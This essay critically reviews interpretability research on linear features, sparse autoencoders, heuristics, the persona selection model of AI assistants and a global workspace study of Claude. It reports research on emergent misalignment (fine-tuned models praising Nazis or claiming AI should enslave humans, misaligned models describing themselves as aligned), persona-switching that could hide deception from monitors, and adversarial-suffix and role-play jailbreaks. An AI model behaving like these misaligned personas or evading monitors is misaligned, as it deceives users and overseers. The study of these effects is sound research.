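The phrase "networks represent features as directions" does not say how many features. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders himself at Google DeepMind, separates two readings:

- **Weak:** a network represents some or many of its features as directions.
- **Strong:** it represents all of its features, or the vast majority, as directions.

He thinks there is good evidence for the weak version, while the strong one is much more speculative. He also identifies a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. If this assumption and the strong version were both true, a long enough list of features would describe everything a network computes. Researchers could then check a network for danger by going through the list, as some have proposed.

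Smith doubts both parts of this. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that doesn't represent anything in its input or output. A network could have a similar direction, which nobody would understand by reading the texts that activate it. A network might also contain knowledge that no particular part of it represents. Smith borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a chess program could move its knights correctly because of many small dispositions, without any single part representing the rule.

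The successes don't answer these doubts, because they came from a method that can only find directions. A thousand interpretable features would support the weak version, but they would be little evidence of how much of the network works in some other way.

Smith objects that people state the hypothesis so vaguely that evidence for one version can be counted as evidence for the other. A discovery such as the Othello board counts as a success for the hypothesis, with no version specified, and defenders can fall back on the weak version when they meet an exception. They can also change what counts as a feature. Olah has proposed a broader definition of linear representation that covers more than single directions. In a discussion of his own essay, Smith said that a vaguer definition of "feature" could probably rescue the hypothesis, and that this was a common move. He considers it an advantage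 that the strong version is easy to refute.

*Toy Models of Superposition* considered three definitions of a feature and used one that Elhage and colleagues called slightly circular, in which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They said they did not want to commit to a definition too early, which was sensible in 2022. Researchers have since tried to state the hypothesis formally and derive testable consequences, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes.

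Changing a definition is not always an evasion. When Engels and colleagues allowed features to be circles, they could predict how moving an activation around the circle would change an answer. But the original strong version of the theory, with one direction for each feature, is now hard to defend. Smith says sparse autoencoders can be useful without it, though they probably need some combination of the weak version and superposition to be true. If he is right, the theory must be partly true to be useful, but much less of it has to be true than its keenest supporters believed.

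### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues think that how well sparse autoencoders do depends on whether researchers already know which concepts matter. The autoencoders did badly in the tests against baselines, where researchers chose a concept in advance and then tried to detect it or make the language model express it. The successes came when nobody knew beforehand which concepts mattered.

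One example is a study by Movva and colleagues (2025) of what makes people engage with a news headline. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines and looked for features that predicted engagement. The concepts the autoencoder learned included protest and "how to" questions. A logistic regression can detect protest only after someone has thought to look for it. The other main example is the work by Lindsey and colleagues, who did not know in advance which concepts Claude would represent while writing a poem or adding two numbers.

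This account is plausible, but Peng and colleagues devised it after seeing the results, and Movva worked on both papers. A stronger test would be to classify new tasks in advance and see whether sparse autoencoders still do well at discovery and badly at other tasks.

The distinction partly resembles the one between a "model for" and a "model of". A list of candidate concepts is a good "model for" in that it suggests what to investigate. It can be useful even if some suggestions are wrong, because people can check them without trusting the autoencoder. For example, they can test directly whether headlines about protest attract readers.

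Peng and colleagues' distinction does not correspond to Keller's. They count steering among the unsuccessful cases, although manipulating things is what Keller had in mind when she described a "model for". They count the work on rhyming couplets among the successful ones, although its aim was to explain how Claude writes them, which makes it a "model of". Their distinction is between proposing an idea and relying on one, and an error does much less harm in the first case. A researcher who sees a feature labelled "coffee" respond to "coffin" can correct the label, but if an engineer has already used that feature to stop a chatbot from talking about coffee, the chatbot will also avoid talking about coffins.

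### Heuristics instead of features

Another response to these problems is to stop treating features as the basic unit. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that researchers look instead for heuristics, which it defines as simple, local functions that a network learns from its training data. For example, a heuristic might add to the evidence for a dog whenever the network detects a dog's ears and snout. In this proposal, features matter only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics.

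Researchers looking for heuristics would ask what a part of the network does with its input, rather than what a direction stands for. They could try to explain a single answer without listing everything the network represents, whereas researchers looking for features may spend a long time trying to complete that list. It would also matter less whether "red triangle" is one feature or two, as long as people can understand the rule that uses it.

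There is some evidence that language models use heuristics for particular tasks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, reports that a small set of neurons explains much of how language models do basic arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and makes the matching answers more likely. The researchers suggest that these neurons together produce the result, without any general method of addition.

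The essay presents the proposal as a strong claim worth stating even though it might be false, and admits that some versions are unfalsifiable because a person could describe any computation with enough heuristics. It replies that the heuristics should also be understandable to people, which a test could show to be wrong. But the definition doesn't imply that they will be understandable. Each logic gate in a computer is simple, and nobody can understand a computer by reading a list of its gates. The essay also notes that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers would probably find many of them even if they were only a small part of what a network does.

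The two units may also be compatible. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game of Othello, the network often determines the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be read. They suggest it may be using simpler rules at that stage, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet changing the network's representation of the board along their directions still changed its predictions.

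## Personas: a psychological model of AI assistants

While features and heuristics describe a language model by its parts, a psychological model describes an AI assistant as a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, someone who chats with Claude is mostly dealing with the Assistant, which is something like a character in a story the network generates.

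Marks and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, start their argument from what it takes to predict text. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Readers can call David ambitious without calling the network ambitious. Similarly, Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, even if it would be a mistake to attribute any to the network.

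*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A man who writes formally at work and casually to his friends still has one persona. The paper treats the idea that language models simulate personas as a hypothesis. It also points out that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant may have values that nobody chose.

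### Simulators, role play and layers

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a writer using the name janus published the essay "Simulators". Janus argued that a network trained only to predict text is a simulator, which can produce agents without being an agent itself, much as the laws of physics produce people but have no goals. The essay presents this as an account of what such networks really are.

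Murray Shanahan and two colleagues were more cautious in 2023, recommending the phrase "role play" as a way to say what a chatbot "knows" or "wants" without implying that it has a human mind. One of their examples also shows how a chatbot differs from a human actor. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and when the user gives up, it names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person would have had one object in mind from the start. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that a network maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

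Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, proposed a three-layer model in late 2024. The surface layer consists of reflexes triggered by certain words or contexts, much as a diner might reply "you too" when a waiter says "enjoy your meal". The middle layer is a fairly stable character, and the deepest layer predicts text and has no values of its own. The layers can override one another. If someone fills a very long prompt with fake conversations in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, the predictive layer may continue the pattern regardless of what the character would have done. Kulveit based his model mostly on long conversations with language models. He describes it as closer to psychology than to neuroscience, and says it isn't meant to match the system in detail. He also warns that such descriptions may become self-fulfilling, because language models learn from text about language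 models.

The persona selection model is more ambitious than Kulveit's sketch, since Marks and colleagues look for evidence inside the network as well as in its behaviour. But they claim only that they have found the model useful for several years, and they say they are unsure how complete it is.

### What sort of person would write this code?

Jan Betley and colleagues made the discovery that did most to support the persona view. In early 2025 they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o and a copy fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers.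 Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

To explain it, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the answer in a training example. They predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. A programmer who puts a security hole in someone's code may be malicious, careless, or making a sarcastic joke. Training on such code therefore shifts the Assistant towards all three kinds of character, and a malicious character will also give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

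In its strictest form, this is ordinary reasoning about probabilities:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the Assistant is at first 94 per cent likely to be competent and honest, 5 per cent likely to be careless, and 1 per cent likely to be malicious. Suppose also that, when nobody has asked for a security hole, the honest programmer leaves one in 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 20 per cent and the malicious one 50 per cent. Then each insecure example changes the odds:

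| Character | Before training | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Careless | 5% | 41% | 5% |
| Malicious | 1% | 20% | 95% |

Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support this strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters the network already has.

Nobody seems to have published this reasoning as a forecast. The persona idea had been around since 2022, yet experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published failed to anticipate the result. A believer in personas could also have explained the opposite result just as confidently, had the fine-tuned model turned out sloppy but kind. Most insecure code is written by people who don't know any better. If careless programmers leave a security hole as often as malicious ones, 50 per cent of the time, then after five examples the Assistant is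 83 per cent likely to be careless and only 17 per cent likely to be malicious.

This objection is partly right. Even with the second set of numbers, the malicious share rises from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The persona selection model therefore implies some increase in bad behaviour, as long as malicious people write such code more often than honest ones. But we can learn very little from it about the size of the increase, because nobody knows what numbers to put in.

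Other results of the same type leave less room for invention. Language models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to think of a modern subculture whose use of these names would make this the wrong inference. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who leads the group behind several of these experiments, describes training a language model on harmless preferences, such as a favourite soup and composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's. After training, the model identified itself as Hitler. A person checking the examples one by one for safety would have found nothing wrong.

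The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona theory explains many observations, including emergent misalignment, even though it doubts whether personas can keep a superintelligent system safe.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Betley and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class on computer security. The assistant's answers contained the same kind of code, but the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. The calculation above gives the same result, because an honest programmer would also write insecure code when asked for it. If all three characters comply nine times out of ten, each example multiplies their shares by the same factor, so the shares stay at 94, 5 and 1 per cent.

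This was a real test, because asking for insecure code would have made no difference if the code alone had caused the trouble. Later in 2025, Wichers et al. and Tan et al. turned the finding into a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on flawed data add an instruction that requests the flaw, then leave the instruction out when people use the finished system. Marks et al. compare this to a school play, where praising a child for playing a bully teaches the child to act, while praise for real bullying may turn the child into a bully.

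The technique also works on traits unrelated to character. Tan and colleagues trained a language model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model wrote in capitals but answered in English. Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation than personas, which is that when the prompt already makes an output likely, training needs to make less of a general change to the network.

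This weaker assumption is enough to explain why inoculation works, just as Bohr's list of energies was enough to predict the helium line without the orbits. But the persona selection model is still needed to explain why training a model on insecure code should lead it to praise Nazis. The school play analogy may also still prompt someone to try the technique on a new problem. The persona selection model can guide other training choices too. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. He could train it to answer "I don't know" when someone asks for them, or to answer that it can't say. The first answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect it to produce an Assistant that is more willing to lie elsewhere. They offer this as a prediction rather than a result, and it would be easy to test.

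### Looking for the characters inside the network

If post-training selects a character that the network had already learned, some trace of that character should exist before post-training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active when fine-tuning produces misalignment. Turning it up made the model misbehave, and turning it down reduced the misbehaviour. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. A little further training on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, reversed the misalignment.

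Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) built such directions deliberately and called them persona vectors. To make one for "evil", they asked a language model the same questions twice, first instructing it to be evil and then instructing it not to be. They averaged the activations in each condition and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the answers more evil. They then fine-tuned two small language models on various datasets. The further a dataset moved the activations along a trait's direction, the more strongly the trait tended to show up in the answers afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. They could also use the vectors to flag troublesome data before training began.

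That is a real prediction, but it depends little on the persona selection model. The method needs only a trait that lies along a direction, which the linear model of features already supplies. The persona selection model adds the claim that a character's traits occur together.

The Assistant Axis is closer to what the persona selection model requires. In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of three open language models as each played 275 characters, and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. The default Assistant lay at one extreme, with helpful professionals towards the same end. Pushing the activations away from that end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Emotional conversations could cause a similar drift without steering, and limiting the drift roughly halved the harmful answers to prompts that used a role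 to get round a model's safety training. Lu and colleagues also found the same axis in versions of the models that had not been through post-training. It could easily have been absent there, since post-training might have built the Assistant from scratch. Marks and colleagues published a month later, so they could use this result as evidence but not predict it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that Marks and colleagues had set out six months earlier. They compared four open language models before and after training on misaligned data. After this training, features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation were stronger, while features for safety and for being an assistant were weaker. Steering a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering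 could also bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

This counts in favour of the persona selection model, which had implied that the features would come from characters like these. It was not a very risky prediction, because Wang and colleagues had already seen something similar. Most other theories would also lead us to expect that a direction that makes answers villainous would respond to text about villains.

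*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims more than its evidence supports. It reports that probes can detect emotion in a language model's activations equally well before and after post-training, and calls this direct support for the persona selection model. But anyone who thinks that post-training changes a network only slightly would expect the same result, whether or not the network contains characters. The paper also goes further than Marks and colleagues by concluding that psychological methods are "the right tools for the structure that is actually there".

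They warn that the evidence from inside networks may be biased, because the representations a network keeps from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than those it develops later. If so, current methods will mostly find the older ones, and the persona selection model will look better supported than it is. They compare this to searching under a streetlight. Some features do appear only after post-training. One study put these at under 1 per cent of the total, but its method may have the same bias.

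### Stories about machines

One of the first things a network learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. This could be a problem because many AIs in fiction are murderous. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, up to the words "my secret goal of". The network continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Nothing in its training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so it seems to have supplied the secret goal that a fictional AI would have.

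Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether such stories affect behaviour. They pre-trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on datasets that differed in how they portrayed AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. The effects weakened after post-training but did not disappear.

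Here the prediction came before the experiment. Several people had warned that writing about dangerous AI might help to produce it, and they based the warning on the same picture of a network that selects a character to play. The linear model of features would not have led anyone to expect the full result. But explaining the result does not require a rich character with a psychology, because a network that had only learned to associate the word "AI" with bad behaviour would have produced the same figures.

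### When the Assistant makes no sense

Language models also do things that no human character would do. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", despite being good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a character in a story saying that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number to send a coded message. Marks and colleagues argue that only the coded message would be evidence against the persona selection model, because in the other two cases the author is still trying to write the character well. They think most odd errors are of the first two kinds.

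When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the answer was yes, but began its reply with no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. The network clearly had the right answer, so ignorance can't explain the mistake. Marks and colleagues suggest that it had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. Kulveit's model explains the mistake more naturally, as a surface reflex that the character has to correct, but a model with a separate layer for reflexes can explain almost any mistake.

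Adversarial strings are even harder to explain in terms of a persona. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find sequences of near-gibberish that make a language model comply with harmful requests. These sequences would not persuade any character. Marks and colleagues say that the strings exploit a bug in the network, which keeps simulating the Assistant but does so badly.

Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they resemble the excuses of Lakatos's astronomer. Researchers could check some of them. If a language model miscounts letters because it can't count them, it should also miscount them when it continues a page from a textbook. If it miscounts only as the Assistant, limited ability is not the reason. Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their model. But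 they also allow faulty simulation to explain such behaviour, so the test works only if someone specifies beforehand which faults the network has.

### One villain or several?

If fine-tuning on bad behaviour selects a malicious character, that character should be recognisable wherever it appears. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning the language model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each version each of 350 questions ten times and recorded how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

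| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Gave a harmful answer at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six versions behaved badly, but only the first three described themselves accordingly, while the other three described themselves as aligned every time. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code version one of its own answers next to a substitute, it picked out its own answer 97 per cent of the time if the answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent if it was very harmful. They found a similar division in initial tests on a second model, Llama 3.1 70B.

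Fine-tuning on insecure code, Marks and colleagues' main example, produces a character that behaves like a villain but describes itself as a good assistant. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that there is no single malicious persona, and observe that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. A defender could answer that villains lie, and that someone who hides security holes in code is likely to deny being one. That may be correct, but then the persona selection model would fit a confession and a denial equally well. Researchers could test the defender's answer by checking whether features for deception are active while the fine-tuned model describes itself. Preliminary work by Weckauff and colleagues suggests instead that training could change harmful behaviour and leave self-assessment mostly unchanged, since the directions for the two were nearly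 at right angles in every version.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages the network's ability to play characters at all. They fine-tuned four language models on insecure code and had each answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. The characters had become cruder and also less stable, with the same character giving different answers to the same question.

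Some of this is a side effect of any fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente's measure of stability fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60 per cent after training on secure code. They ruled out some more mundane explanations. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed the questionnaire's instructions perfectly in a task that involved no characters. In one of the four models, the activations for different characters also varied in fewer directions than before.

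If they are right, the persona selection model is incomplete, because it assumes that the other characters survive while the Assistant changes. But their finding is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment, since it seems unlikely that so little training would rebuild a damaged ability. Perhaps the training brings back the old Assistant and leaves the other characters crude. The Assistant's behaviour alone couldn't show whether this happens, but giving the questionnaire to a repaired model would.

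### Who is in charge?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. This matters more for safety than the other open questions. If the character explains everything, developers need only give the Assistant a good one, but that may not be enough if something else in the network also pursues goals.

Views differ on how the network relates to the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature, usually drawn as a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might develop a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose one character, Alice, knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, knows about nothing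 after 2020. If developers train the network to answer questions well but deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate an Alice who lies. Or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would deceive the user without either character lying, so a monitor that looked for a lying character would miss the deception.

One reason to expect the Assistant to account for most of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour is that a network that has already learned to simulate people with goals can satisfy its post-training more easily by reusing that ability than by developing goals of its own. Evolution similarly adapted the same bones into arms, wings and flippers. But networks can also learn to pursue goals without characters to copy, as they did in chess and Go by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues expect much longer post-training to give networks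 more opportunity to develop goals this way. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they say this is only an impression. Long training might also gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the original text, which would make it hard to say whether the persona selection model had failed.

One of their experiments shows how difficult it is to decide between the views. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a pleasant probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the network had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, whereas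 the same network before post-training gave each side about an even chance.

The Assistant was not speaking, so its preferences must have affected something beyond its own dialogue. This rules out the idea that the network is still a pure predictor of text. But believers in the shoggoth can say that the network itself has acquired the preferences, and believers in the operating system can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues admit that their observations don't provide much evidence for one view over another.

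### Testing behaviour severely

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more general objection to finding a psychology inside a network in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticise researchers who look for a pattern of activations that does some of what a belief, desire or intention does, and then call it a belief, desire or intention. They argue that the match is too fragile, because other mental states would pass the same tests.

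The best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she does and have to be fairly consistent, but a belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To find out which one she has, we would watch her in the courtroom and at home. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't make this distinction.

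Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour across many kinds of conversation, and to use severe tests. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. They borrow an example from the study of electric fish. Physiologists had mapped in detail how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produces a much narrower signal only when they watched the fish hunt. When they then applied narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

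They don't discuss the persona selection model, and part of their criticism doesn't apply to it, since much of the evidence for it is behavioural. The criticism applies more strongly where researchers name a direction "evil" or "toxic persona" after testing it in a few settings. Similarly, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception, emergent misalignment and other human-sounding failures rely on ambiguous concepts and need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulatory decisions on them.

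Weckauff and colleagues' experiment is close to what Friedman and Duede ask for, because it followed one supposed character through several situations and found that the character was inconsistent in half the cases. The experiment would have been a severe test if someone had first used the persona selection model to predict which of the six versions would admit to being misaligned. To make that prediction, a researcher would have to say what sort of person gives bad legal advice, what sort gives bad medical advice, and why only the second would admit it.

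## A theory of the brain used to search a language model

The persona selection model draws on psychology, and in July 2026 another group at Anthropic drew on neuroscience. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a theory of how people become conscious of things to decide what to look for inside Claude. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the theory is true of people, and some results from a large test published in 2025 counted against it. The case therefore separates a theory's truth in its own field from its usefulness in another, two things that are usually mixed together.

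### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, which run at the same time and without awareness. They compete for a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. Someone driving a familiar route may steer and brake without thinking about it. If a ball rolls into the road, information about the ball becomes available for speech, memory, planning and movement.

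Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres, densest in the prefrontal cortex and a few other regions. It predicts that information in the workspace has several properties:

- **Report:** people can put it into words.
- **Broadcast:** many different processes can use it.
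- **Limited capacity:** little fits in at once, so people who are busy with one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.
- **Ignition:** about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either spreads suddenly and sustains itself or dies away. A stimulus at the threshold of visibility can do either.

The theory is about access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like, and disagree about how the two are related. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is just its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so for them there is no further question about how the two are related.

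### How the theory stands for brains

The Cogitate Consortium published the best-known test of the workspace theory in *Nature* in 2025, comparing it with integrated information theory. According to the second theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, and is located mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the design and the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients who already had them, electrodes inside the skull.

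The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what a person saw. It also predicted a burst of ignition when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the contents of consciousness change both times. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, and that regions there would stay synchronised.

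Both theories were partly right. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of picture, and its activity briefly synchronised with that of visual areas. But there was generally no ignition when the picture vanished, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some details that people could plainly see. Responses at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the predicted sustained synchrony was missing.

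Defenders of the workspace theory replied that everyone saw every picture clearly, so the study never compared seen with unseen stimuli, the comparison that provides most of the theory's evidence. They also suggested that people may not have paid attention when a picture vanished, because their task did not depend on it. That may be right, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the prediction knowing what the task would be. In 2026, Dehaene and Naccache still described ignition as well established. Unlike caloric, which physicists have given up, the workspace theory is still unresolved, with some support and some failed predictions.

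### Looking for what a network could say

A language model has no prefrontal cortex, so Gurnee and colleagues started from report. They wanted to find the activations that dispose Claude to say a particular word, even if it never does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, begins with an average for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts to get J_ℓ. A network normally turns its last-layer activation into a score for each word by multiplying it by a matrix, W_U. Multiplying a middle-layer activation by J_ℓ and then by W_U (with a rescaling in between) gives a list of the words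 that this activation tends to make the network output, at that position or a later one. Each word or word fragment therefore has its own direction in the layer's activation space.

The averaging helps separate the network's general tendency to output "spider" from how it uses the concept in a particular text. J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations at any layer. The construction assumes that features are directions, so the study relies on that model of features as well as on neuroscience.

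When Claude processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

### What the tests found

They took a list of properties from the theory and tested J-space for each, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

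| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Claude thinks of an item, such as a sport, and the researchers swap in another before it answers | Swapping the J-space part of the concept put the new item among the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials; swapping the rest did so in 5% |
| Deliberate control | Claude copies a sentence while thinking about something else, such as citrus fruit | The J-lens often listed the other subject, and almost never did so without the instruction |
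| Reasoning | The researchers swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" | The answer changed to match in 70% of 50 problems |
| Broadcast | They make the same swap in several questions about one thing, such as France's capital, language and continent | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials |
| Limited capacity | Claude reads a long list of unrelated words | About six of the words were present at a time |

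Gurnee and colleagues defined J-space by its effect on what Claude says, so it was bound to have some connection with report. The definition did not guarantee the reasoning result in the same way. They also represented the unspoken step using a method other than the J-lens, and split that representation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 per cent of trials.

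The evidence for broadcast is more uneven. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total only to 101 out of 192. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in a form the J-lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens will miss some things because it finds only single words or fragments.

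The researchers found further evidence for broadcast in the network's structure. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads seemed to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. In an experiment where Claude had to name a concept inserted into its activations, switching these heads off cut its success rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate.

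The estimate of capacity depends on what counts as one item. Around 25 word directions are typically active at once, well above the three or four items usually given for human working memory. But after Claude had read a few animals from a list of 80, the directions for nearly all 80 were present, including those for animals it had not yet read. Together, these directions seem to represent the category "animals" rather than 80 separate thoughts.

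### Automatic and deliberate

The theory also implies that well-practised tasks can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.

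A second experiment used the length of a line of text, which Claude has to track to know where to start a new line. While Claude was continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how long the line was, Claude answered 46, and numbers did appear. A swap changed that answer to 65, but the same swap did not affect where Claude broke the line. These experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the contrast was very clear.

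A broader test, in which Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, gave less clear results. With the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on problems with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while Claude could still judge the sentiment of a text or whether a sentence was grammatical. But it could also still answer multiple-choice exam questions, a task few people would call automatic. The blogger thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, notes that the study does not define "automatic" exactly, beyond not needing J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could adopt this as the definition for language models. That would make the theory's prediction impossible to refute, because any task Claude could still do after the ablation would count as automatic.

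### What the theory contributed

In *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) writes that the analogy with conscious thought led the researchers to the J-lens. The study itself credits Gurnee and Jack Lindsey with both the method and the connection to conscious access, but does not specify which came first. Lindsey told Dehaene and Naccache that the group had looked for reportable representations and then found that the rest of the network used them in reasoning.

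Researchers would probably have run some of the experiments without the theory. The J-lens refines an older tool, the logit lens, which applies W_U directly to a middle layer and finds much of the same content. Other researchers had already used the logit lens to find an unspoken step in a network's reasoning and change the answer. Lindsey's earlier work on rhymes had also found planned words without using a theory of consciousness.

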